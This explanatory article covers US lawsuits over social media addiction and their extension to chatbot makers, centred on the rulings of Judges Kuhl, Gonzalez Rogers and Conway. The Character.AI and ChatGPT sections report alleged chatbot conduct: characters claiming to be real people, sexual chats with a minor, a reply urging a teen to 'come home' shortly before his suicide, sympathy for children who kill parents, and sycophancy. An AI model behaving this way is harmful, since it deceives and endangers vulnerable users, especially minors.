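# Social media addiction lawsuits and the liability of AI chatbot makers

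## Product liability law and the two main defences

Social media addiction lawsuits are claims by young people, families, school districts and state governments in the United States that platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube injured their users. Since October 2024 families have brought closely related claims against chatbot makers, first the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, and then OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The alleged injuries include depression, eating disorders, psychosis and suicide.

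Both groups of plaintiffs argue that the injury was caused by how the company designed its product, not by what somebody said on it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarized the social media plaintiffs' argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). They describe how the platforms work, allege that this design addicts minors, and connect compulsive use to anxiety, depression and self-harm. Many of the features they blame don't depend on what anybody posts, such as an endless feed, late-night notifications, and a Facebook account deletion process that takes about seven taps and a 30-day wait.

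The chatbot complaints follow the same pattern. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and described his death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Jacob Irwin's suit, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), contains almost the same sentence. It alleges that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder that put him in psychiatric facilities for 63 days, and that OpenAI gave its customers no warning.

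The companies reply that content caused the harm. Judge Carolyn Kuhl noted in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has argued more than once that the "gravamen" (the real substance) of the claims is injury from content. The dispute is important because US law shields online companies from many claims about content, but it is much less clear whether they are protected from claims about design.

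### Negligence, strict liability and defects

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. The most familiar tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. California's standard jury instruction for product negligence claims, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant was careless in designing, making or supplying the product, and that this carelessness was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The evidence is therefore mostly about what the company's staff knew and what they did about it.

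Strict product liability does not depend on whether the seller was careful. Most states take their rule from the Restatement, a summary of US case law that courts can adopt. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes it. The 1965 version, reprinted in CALI's textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes the seller of a dangerously defective product liable even if the seller "has exercised all possible care".

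Judges adopted strict liability because of mass production, as SCOCAblog's 2026 essay *The platform is the product* explains. Buyers no longer dealt directly with manufacturers, so they had no contract to sue on, and they could rarely identify the careless step inside a factory. Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can foresee hazards and insure against them, while an injured buyer may face ruin. The Supreme Court of California adopted that reasoning in 1963. But strict liability does not make a company pay for every injury. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives the example of a driver who crashes a car with no defect into a bicycle shop. The plaintiff still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them.

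Product defects come in three kinds, and the machine in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* can illustrate all of them. The case, decided by the Supreme Court of California (Tobriner, 1978), concerned a high-lift loader, which is similar to a large forklift. Ray Barker, a substitute operator with little instruction, was raising lumber on a sloping building site when his co-workers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and falling lumber hit him.

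If Barker's loader had left the factory with a cracked bolt, that would have been a manufacturing defect, because that one machine would have departed from its blueprint. Barker instead complained of a design defect, a danger present in every unit. The model had no outriggers, the extending arms that steady a crane, and no roll bar or seat belts, which left him no sensible choice but to leap. The third kind of defect is a failure to warn. If the maker had known the loader was unsafe on steep ground and never told operators, the machine could have been defective however well the factory had built it.

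Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a plaintiff who claims a company failed to warn of a risk must show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, at the time of sale. The plaintiff must also show that ordinary consumers were unlikely to recognise the risk and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm. A plaintiff can bring a failure-to-warn claim in negligence as well as in strict liability. A company can respond to the negligence claim by showing that it had sensible reasons for not warning, but those reasons are no defence to strict liability.

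The social media and chatbot plaintiffs rely on design and warning claims. They rarely allege manufacturing defects, because they don't claim that an individual copy of the product differed from its intended design.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test (California judges usually call it "risk-benefit"), a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the alternatives available. A reasonable alternative design is a safer version the maker could have built at acceptable cost.

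States differ on what each side must prove. In California, a plaintiff needs to win on only one of the two tests, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025). Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design was not defective. The 1998 Restatement instead makes an alternative design part of the definition of a defect, which CALI describes as controversial because it appears to require the injured person to prove that such a design existed. Texas does require the plaintiff to prove a safer alternative.

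Barker's trial is a fair example of such arguments. A competitor offered outriggers as an option on a taller loader, which suggested that they were feasible. The defence expert answered that outriggers would have given Barker's loader the abilities of a crane, and that seat belts would have slowed an operator who had to get out quickly. Similar disputes are now arising over software. McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, raises the question of whether a "safer" algorithm is just a less effective one.

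### Products and services

Strict product liability applies only to products. If a judge decides that an app is a service, the strict liability claims fail and the plaintiff has to rely on negligence or some other tort.

Product liability law has traditionally excluded services because a plumber or a doctor deals with the customer directly and does an individual job, which makes carelessness easier to prove. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but it also covers other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar. Apps don't fit neatly into either category. They are intangible and show each user a different feed, but the company ships the same software to everyone and has no personal dealings with most users. SCOCAblog argues that this makes platform features products in every way that mattered to Traynor. Courts disagree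 on the question. Kuhl has held that social media platforms are not products, while Gonzalez Rogers decides feature by feature.

Whether a claim is labelled product liability or negligence matters less than the effort lawyers put into the question might suggest. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in K.G.M., a case known by the plaintiff's initials, although no product liability claim reached the jury. A California appeal court once wrote that in design cases "no practical difference exists between negligence and strict liability", a line the Judicial Council of California quotes in its notes. That is probably too strong. A plaintiff with a strict liability claim can benefit from the shifted burden of proof and can sue a distributor who had no part in the design, and the company's good intentions are irrelevant to the claim.

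### Section 230 and the First Amendment

The first of the two main defences is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The statute also overrides inconsistent state law, so it can defeat these suits, most of which rest on state tort law.

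The second defence is that a feed or a chatbot's output is speech, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution therefore bars courts from awarding damages for it.

Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by basing their claims on a platform's design rather than its content. Judge Kuhl made the same distinction in September 2025, ruling that a company's decision to allow certain content cannot be the basis of negligence, but that experts may testify about the platform's design (Law360, *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm*, 2025).

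That line is easier to draw for a feed than for a chatbot. A feed selects and orders posts that other people wrote. The social media plaintiffs allege, for instance, that TikTok records how long a user spends on each video and may hold back one the user will like until it predicts the user would otherwise leave. A judge can at least try to consider that timing apart from the video. A chatbot writes the text itself, using a model that first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The developer then shapes how the model behaves through post-training, typically with sample answers and ratings of the model's own answers. A model's warmth, its readiness to refuse a request and its sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests) depend heavily on this stage.

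The Section 230 defence is weaker for a chatbot company because it is much harder for the company to point to "another" provider who supplied the words. But because the chatbot's design produces those words, the company can argue that a complaint about its model's responses is a complaint about speech.

### How the cases move through the courts

A case begins with a complaint, which sets out unproven allegations. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California. The judge assumes that every alleged fact is true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a plaintiff who survives this stage has shown only that the legal theory is viable. In discovery, each side then obtains the other's documents and questions witnesses under oath. Either side can next ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.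 (In California, a request that covers only part of a case is called summary adjudication.) If the judge refuses, a real dispute remains. When Kuhl refused the plaintiffs' request to strike out the social media companies' defences before trial, she left the cause of the injuries to the jury. Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* rightly stressed that such rulings do not determine liability. Judges also screen expert witnesses. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025) reports that Kuhl let 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation testify. She found their methods reliable enough for a jury to hear, which does not mean she found their conclusions correct.

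At trial the plaintiff generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A verdict rests on tested evidence, so it carries much more weight than anything earlier in the case, but it settles the facts of only that case and can be overturned on appeal. Barker's jury sided with the loader's makers by 10 votes to 2, but the Supreme Court of California reversed because the trial judge had defined a design defect wrongly. In a Texas case that CALI reprints, a truck owner won $215,380 from Ford, then lost the award for a similar reason and had to face a new trial. Appeal courts mostly review questions of law, and their published decisions bind the trial courts below them, unlike a single trial judge's ruling. These decisions tend to come late. The free-speech group FIRE points out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, its page on the first Character.AI suit, that a defendant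 in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Many cases settle before an appeal, usually with a payment and no finding about who was right.

When hundreds of people sue over the same thing in federal court, a panel of judges can send all the cases to one judge for everything that happens before trial. This is called multidistrict litigation, or MDL. California's equivalent is the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP. In both, each plaintiff keeps a separate case and has to prove a separate injury, unlike in a class action.

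Three of these groups matter most here. The federal social media cases (MDL 3047) are before Judge Gonzalez Rogers in the Northern District of California. The California social media cases (JCCP 5255) are before Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles, and the California ChatGPT cases (JCCP 5431) have been in San Francisco since February 2026. The federal group is unwieldy. By late 2023 it included hundreds of individual suits, more than 140 actions by school districts and others by over thirty state attorneys general. The individual plaintiffs shared a master complaint of nearly 300 pages with eighteen claims. Gonzalez Rogers had them pick five claims to argue first, and those five alone involved the law of New York, Georgia and Oregon. McGuireWoods put the number of active cases at over 2,200 in February 2026.

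No court could try that many cases one at a time, so judges choose a few for bellwether trials, which show how the others may go. Each verdict binds only the parties to that trial, but lawyers on both sides use it to estimate what the remaining cases are worth, and often to negotiate a settlement of the whole group. A single verdict is weak evidence for these estimates because the next jury will hear about a different child with a different history, who may have used different apps.

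## 2021 to 2023: courts separate social media design from content

The most important early ruling on harmful app design concerned a car crash. On 28 May 2017 three young men, two aged 17 and one aged 20, were driving through Walworth County, Wisconsin. Their car reached 123 miles per hour, left the road at about 113 and hit a tree, killing all three. Minutes before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed on a photo or video.

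The parents of two of them sued Snap, Snapchat's maker, for negligent design. Snapchat gives users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and the parents alleged that many users believed a 100-mile-an-hour snap would win one. They also alleged that Snap knew or should have known this from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit. Snap warned users against using the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings didn't work.

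A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (Wardlaw, 2021). Under the court's test, Section 230 protects a company only if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue came from somebody else. Nobody disputed that Snap met the first condition, but Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw held that the case did not meet the other two.

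A publisher's job, she wrote, is to review material, edit it and decide whether to post it or take it down, whereas a manufacturer's duty is to avoid supplying an unreasonably dangerous product. Snap could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted. The claim also did not depend on information from anyone else, because Snap had built the filter and the reward system itself.

Snap objected that the claim depended on users being able to show their speed to other people. Wardlaw accepted that publishing could be one cause of the crash, but reasoned that publishing is a cause of nearly everything Snap does, because Snap is a publishing business. She wrote that Snap's duty to design a safe product was still "fully independent of Snap's role in monitoring or publishing third-party content". In a footnote, she added that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the boys other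 users' speeding videos, even if those videos had encouraged them. The court did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

Critics disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, the law professor Goldman (2021) described two possible readings. The broad reading is that Section 230 never applies to a claim of defective design. The narrow reading, which he thought more likely, is that it still applies whenever the alleged defect produces content from users, and that would cover most lawsuits. The digital rights group EFF also read the case narrowly. Techdirt's *Why The Ninth Circuit's Decision In Lemmon V. Snap Is Wrong* argued against the result because the filter was a tool for users' own expression and the case was really about what a user said with it.

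### From one filter to a whole app

Plaintiffs' lawyers could follow the ruling by naming a feature the company had built, alleging that it hurt users whatever they were looking at, and proposing a fix that left users' posts unchanged. The federal proceeding began on 6 October 2022, according to Daily Journal's *Another judge says social media companies must face claims of targeting minors*. Tech Policy Press reports that the federal plaintiffs filed their master complaint in March 2023 and amended it in April. The California plaintiffs filed theirs in May.

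The pattern was harder to apply to addiction. The Speed Filter was one tool, and the injury happened within minutes of its use. The new plaintiffs complained about years spent on several apps, looking mostly at other people's posts.

Three children served as the test cases for the first California ruling. M.C. had used Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and alleged addiction, anorexia, depression and a suicide attempt. M.P. alleged addiction, anorexia and depression from Instagram and TikTok. L.J.S.'s parents said their child had secretly used Facebook and Instagram, which they would never have allowed.

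School districts and local governments had a separate master complaint in the federal proceeding, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed to proceed in part in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. State attorneys general also sued Meta, and in October 2024 the same court allowed most of their claims to proceed in its *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss*.

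The complaints describe many features besides the feed. Some use unpredictable rewards, on the principle that people repeat an action more compulsively when they can't tell which attempt will be rewarded. Instagram allegedly waits until a post has several likes before notifying the user, to make the notification more effective. Snapchat's "streaks" reward friends who keep up regular contact. The plaintiffs cite Snap's 2018 research, in which over a third of users said keeping a streak going was extremely or very important.

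Other complaints concern missing protections. Facebook blocks a child who enters an age under 13, but allegedly lets the same child immediately enter an earlier birthday. The California plaintiffs listed 22 alternative designs, including stronger age checks, time limits and a feed with a beginning and an end.

### Judge Kuhl: negligence without a product

Judge Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled first, on 13 October 2023. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), she held that the platforms are not products and dismissed all four product liability claims, including two that were labelled negligence but based on product law. She allowed a general negligence claim to continue against all the companies. She also allowed a fraudulent concealment claim against Meta, because the plaintiffs alleged that it had hidden research on how its apps affect young people.

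She gave three reasons for rejecting product liability. The first was that courts adopted strict liability to deal with the problems of mass production, which she thought don't arise with social media. Users deal with the company directly, and the software adapts to each of them, whereas a factory makes uniform goods.

The plaintiffs pointed out that California courts had treated even electricity and aerial navigation charts as products. Kuhl answered that an inaccurate chart has the same defect for every pilot. The plaintiffs also couldn't argue that the information in a feed was inaccurate, like the chart's, without inviting a Section 230 defence. Strict liability exists partly to allocate the cost of dangers nobody anticipated, but Kuhl wrote that there was "no moral ambiguity" in the allegations that the companies had intended compulsive use.

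Kuhl's second reason was that a jury could not sensibly apply either test for a design defect, because social media has no single expected function to measure the design against. People expect a lawn mower to cut grass, but a grandmother opens a social media app to see pictures of her grandchildren, a business to find customers, and a teenager to get comments on her photographs.

This is the weakest of the three. The consumer expectations test depends on how safe people expect a thing to be. Users who want quite different things from an app may still all expect that it won't addict their children, and the complaint alleged that they do.

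The third reason was that the plaintiffs' case is about what the companies did through their algorithms. Kuhl compared forcing this conduct into product law to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". Negligence suited it better. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care in managing their property, and she noted that a state appeal court had recently applied this rule to a scooter rental company after a pedestrian tripped over a badly parked scooter. Courts make exceptions only for clear policy reasons, and she found none here, since the companies allegedly foresaw the harm and had total control over how their platforms worked.

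The companies compared the plaintiffs to a teenager who attends several high schools and then sues them all without saying which one caused the harm. Kuhl replied that each plaintiff had alleged harm from each app used, and that how much each app had contributed was a question for later.

Because of her ruling, no product liability claim reached the K.G.M. jury in 2026. The plaintiffs lost the chance to shift the burden of proof on design, but their evidence about what the companies knew fits a negligence claim well. Her first two reasons would apply more strongly to a chatbot, which varies more between users than a feed does.

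### Judge Gonzalez Rogers: one feature at a time

A month later, on 14 November, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on similar questions in the federal cases. She rejected the "all or nothing" positions of both the companies, who said that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred all the claims, and the plaintiffs, who said that they barred none. Instead, she considered each alleged defect separately. She asked first whether Section 230 barred a claim about it, then whether the First Amendment did, and only then whether the feature was a product.

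For Section 230, she used the test from *Lemmon*, which was whether the company could fix the problem without changing how it publishes other people's content. She found that Section 230 did not bar the claim about age checks, because a company could use the result to tell parents that their child had an account. It did not bar the claim about appearance filters either, because the plaintiffs argued that a child can be hurt by seeing an altered version of their own face, even if they never post it. It did bar the claim about recommending children's accounts to adult strangers, because a user's profile is content from somebody else and the only fix the plaintiffs offered was to stop recommending it.

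Claims over notifications can fail under either Section 230 or the First Amendment. Section 230 covers alerts about other users' posts, but not alerts about Snapchat's own awards, because Snap creates those. However, that makes the awards Snap's speech, and the judge held that the First Amendment protects a company's choice of when and how often to send its own speech. Plaintiffs suing chatbot makers face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

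| Feature the plaintiffs blamed | Section 230 | First Amendment | Reached the product question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks | No bar | No bar | Yes |
| Poor parental controls and no notice to parents | No bar | No bar | Yes |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | No bar | No bar | Yes |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | No bar | No bar | Yes |
| Appearance-altering filters, and no labels on edited images | No bar | No bar | Yes |
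| Poor ways to report child sexual abuse material | No bar | No bar | Yes |
| Timing of notifications about the company's own content | No bar | Bars the claim | No |
| Timing of notifications about other users' content | Bars the claim | Not reached | No |
| Endless feed and autoplay | Bars the claim | Not reached | No |
| Algorithms that promote addictive use | Bars the claim | Not reached | No |
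| Recommending children's accounts to adults, and publishing children's locations | Bars the claim | Not reached | No |
| Short or disappearing posts, and private messages | Bars the claim | Not reached | No |
| No blocks at night or in school hours | Bars the claim | Not reached | No |
| No default limits on time spent | Listed as barred | Not discussed | Also listed as surviving |

The last row reflects an inconsistency in the order, which lists default time limits among the claims that Section 230 bars and, nine pages later, among those that survived.

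Neither defence stopped the failure-to-warn claims, partly because the companies had barely argued the point. The defences also failed to stop a claim of negligence per se, which treats the breach of a safety statute as carelessness. The plaintiffs based that claim on a children's privacy law and a law about reporting child sexual abuse material.

She then considered what counts as a product. The plaintiffs had chosen New York and Georgia law for these claims, but neither state had its own definition, so she used the one in the 1998 Restatement. Under that definition, the plaintiffs had to show that an app is tangible or similar enough to something tangible.

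The plaintiffs first argued that the apps are tangible because they buzz, make sounds and prompt people to swipe. The judge replied that the phone vibrates, not the app. The plaintiffs then compared downloading an app to buying a box from the Container Store, an American chain that sells storage goods. She couldn't see the point of the comparison, and noted that people also reach these platforms through a web browser or find them already installed on a television. The companies' use of the job title "product manager" didn't help the plaintiffs either, because a label doesn't settle the legal question.

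But she wasn't persuaded by the companies' claim that the platforms are simply services either. The cases they cited mostly asserted this with little reasoning. The companies had a better argument that product law doesn't cover ideas. In a 1991 case about a mushroom guide whose readers fell ill, the Ninth Circuit had held that a physical book can be a product but the information in it is not. Gonzalez Rogers accepted this rule and had applied it herself in 2022, when she dismissed a product claim against Netflix over a series about suicide. The Netflix claim would not have existed without that particular show, whereas the social media plaintiffs alleged harm from the design of the platforms.

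The judge rejected both sides' arguments about whole platforms, so she examined the surviving functions individually and let the product liability claims go forward in part. This method helps plaintiffs because one function is much easier to compare to a physical product than a whole platform is. A parental control, for example, does roughly the same job as a childproof cap. The method also makes the outcome depend on where a plaintiff lives. Ohio limits product liability to tangible things, so she dismissed the Ohio product claims permanently. Both sides agreed that four other states don't recognise strict product liability.

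### The endless feed

The two judges came closest to direct conflict over the endless feed. Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 bars a design claim about it, while Kuhl named continuous scrolling among the features that could support negligence. The difference is partly procedural, because a California judge can't dismiss part of a claim on a demurrer. Kuhl therefore needed only one workable theory of negligence to let the whole claim proceed. But she also discussed the feed directly and did not treat it as protected.

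The companies argue that a feed does nothing without the posts in it. In their view, the posts keep people scrolling, and if the posts make them feel worse, that is also an effect of content. The companies told Kuhl that the alleged harms are "inexplicable" without the speech these features deliver. They added that publishers have always arranged other people's material, and that an endless scroll is one way to do it.

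Gonzalez Rogers also reasoned that removing the Speed Filter would not remove any posts, while giving a feed an end would make the company publish less. The plaintiffs answered that the companies designed their algorithms to maximize time spent rather than to choose material people want to see. She thought the motive irrelevant, because otherwise any website that makes money by keeping people interested would lose its protection.

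Kuhl replied first with *Lemmon*, in which content was also a necessary part of what happened, but the Ninth Circuit said that this wasn't enough for immunity. She noted that the plaintiffs had all seen different posts, yet alleged that the same features had addicted them. She thought the design was more like the paper and binding of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets than like the sonnets. She said the companies had found no case in which a plaintiff sued over the way a publisher delivered material rather than over the material itself. She was also willing to accept liability "even if less content is delivered as a result".

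Kuhl relied for that last step on a 1970 Supreme Court decision that let householders refuse sexually provocative mail. The comparison is loose, because the householder had asked for the mail to stop, while the teenager keeps opening the app. It works only if the plaintiffs can prove that addiction had taken away the choice, and Kuhl acknowledged that a jury might find that the posts had addicted them.

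Both judges' distinctions have weaknesses. Gonzalez Rogers allowed claims that a platform should offer a time limit users can switch on, but held that Section 230 bars a claim that the feed should have an end. She reasoned that an optional limit leaves the company free to publish as much as it likes. But a feed that paused every 20 minutes and let users choose whether to continue would also leave every post available, and it's hard to say whether the pause would change publishing or the app. Kuhl's distinction may protect publishers too little. If changing the pace of delivery is never an editorial matter, a court could regulate much of what publishers do by calling it pace.

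Design is easier to separate from content for some injuries than for others. Lost sleep is the easiest case, because it follows from how long a child scrolls and when, almost regardless of what is on the screen. Eating disorders are much harder. The California complaint links them to time spent on the apps, but it also blames "thinspiration" posts that glorify being thin and an advertisement promoting anorexia, and Kuhl acknowledged that those allegations point to content. The most direct evidence would come from showing people the same posts with and without stopping points and comparing the effects.

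The federal plaintiffs could still argue that the companies failed to warn users about the feed. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that a company can warn users about any of the alleged defects without changing what it publishes, and she did not exclude the features whose design Section 230 protects.

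## 2024 to January 2026: the Character.AI case and the question of speech

The California judges had to separate an app's design from what other people posted on it. Character.AI raises a different problem, because the company's own model generates almost everything a user reads. Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued the company in federal court on 22 October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, alleged defective design, failure to warn and negligence, as plaintiffs had in the social media cases.

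The plaintiffs also tried to keep Section 230 out of the case. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) states that the app "does not operate through the exchange of third-party content" and is itself an information content provider. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, and the judge's order contains no ruling on Section 230.

### The alleged facts

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized Garcia's allegations, which she had to assume were true for that order. Sewell began using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without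 the Daenerys character. He quit his school basketball team, spent more time alone in his room and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app, and thought social media was the cause.

His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would think if he came home to it right away. The character urged him to. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

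Those last messages don't mention suicide and would be harmless in most conversations, but Garcia argued that the app's design had made them dangerous for this boy. She alleged that the characters stutter, write "Uhm" and display the dots of a person typing, that many of them insist they are real people, and that Sewell was too young to understand that Daenerys was not a real person. She also complained that the company did not check ages and gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Until August 2024 the app was rated for children 12 and over. According to her complaint, safer designs would have cost little or nothing extra.

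### Why Garcia sued Google

Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on the chatbot model LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched the app in September 2022. Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 it licensed the start-up's model and rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

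Garcia alleged that the founders had left Google to get around its safety rules, and that the 2024 deal left only the shell of a company. Google also had far more money to pay damages than the start-up did.

Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway accepted two theories against it. One treats Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part can be liable for the finished product if it substantially helped to build the part into the design and doing so made the product defective. Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had built the original version of the model, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialized chips.

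The other theory is that Google aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing. This requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Conway relied on internal research in which Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that Twitter had not aided Islamic State by letting it use the site like anybody else. She reasoned that Google, by contrast, had tailored its services to the start-up.

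The evidence of Google's knowledge is thin. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed out that the court could not consider at this stage what Google did about the problem after 2021. Even without such evidence, a general warning about LaMDA is quite different from knowing that another company's app, released a year later, was defective. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued that the ruling contradicted *Taamneh* and threatened any business that supplies computing power. That overstates the threat, since Conway stressed how close this particular relationship was. But large AI developers commonly need customized computing from a cloud company, so the theory could reach well beyond Google.

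### What Judge Conway decided

Conway's order, filed on 21 May 2025, answered two main arguments from Character Technologies' motion to dismiss. The company argued that the First Amendment bars damages for harmful speech, "including speech allegedly resulting in suicide", and that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas (both quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

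On the product question, Florida follows the 1965 Restatement, which gives examples of products but no definition, so Conway looked at how other courts had handled similar claims. Courts had refused to treat the ideas in video games, films and *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit over a crash, because the plaintiff blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea in it. Conway also cited Judge Gonzalez Rogers's feature-by-feature ruling.

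She then sorted Garcia's allegations in much the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content, and the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks, reporting tools and filters as design. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app".

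This is narrower than a ruling that chatbots are products, and it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the text a character produces is design or expression. An age check operates outside the conversation, but a stutter is part of the character's text. Conway listed the stutter as a design choice without explaining why it is not also an expression within the app. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". But everything a model writes is possible only because of how somebody built it, so if that link were enough, the exception for ideas and expressions would disappear.

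The defendants also argued that they had no duty to protect Sewell. In Florida a company usually has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody or control of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the company did not have physical custody of her son, but argued that its control over an app aimed at minors should count instead. Conway found that she had cited no authority for this.

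Conway found a duty on a more general ground. Under a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision about a power company, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they can control has a duty to reduce it or take precautions. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew of the dangers, and they had released the app anyway. The rule applies to many AI developers, but a duty is only the first element of a negligence claim, and Conway did not decide which precautions would have been enough.

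Nearly all of the other claims survived too:

- **Failure to warn.** The defendants objected that Garcia had not shown a habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's devices. Conway knew of no rule requiring that. It was enough that Garcia said she would have stopped him using the app had she known the danger.
- **Negligence per se.** Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Neither side had properly argued whether the chats fit that description, so the claim went ahead.
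- **Deceptive trade practices.** Conway accepted that Sewell could have been misled by characters that insisted they were real. She noted that Garcia had not alleged he believed the app's "therapists" held licences.
- **Unjust enrichment.** The company had received subscription fees and Sewell's personal data. Conway would not assume that access to the app was a fair price for the data.

The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for this claim, and the conduct must target the plaintiff or at least happen in front of her. Garcia did not know about the conversations until after her son's death.

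Conway also dismissed Alphabet from the case at Garcia's request. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders.

### What the order left open

None of this established that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Google could still produce evidence about what it supplied, and every defendant could raise the First Amendment again at summary judgment, at trial or on appeal.

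Conway left open whether Character.AI's output is speech, a point many accounts get wrong. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to rule at that stage that it is. She faulted the defendants for not explaining why words strung together by a language model count as speech, and cited an earlier decision that had let a case continue because no binding authority settled the question.

Several accounts overstated the ruling. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from Garcia's own lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, announced that the outputs "are not protected speech". Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) similarly reported that the judge had placed them outside the First Amendment. NetChoice, a trade group on the opposite side, also overstated the ruling when it urged the court to allow an immediate appeal. Both sides had reason to exaggerate, since Garcia's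 lawyers wanted a precedent and NetChoice wanted the matter to seem urgent. The Free Speech Center reported the ruling correctly, including the words "at this stage".

Two civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also supported an early appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway refused it in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the appeal court reversed her. This suggests the speech question mattered less to the outcome than either side claimed. A complaint about missing age checks, for example, does not depend on whether the characters' words are speech.

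Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before the case reached a jury, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. A few weeks earlier, the company had stopped minors from having open-ended chats. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. Two Texas families had sued in December 2024. One alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. One of the Colorado suits concerned Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13.

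Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court papers gave no terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements. Without the amounts, nobody outside the cases can tell whether the companies feared losing or wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The settlement also meant that no appeal court would review Conway's order.

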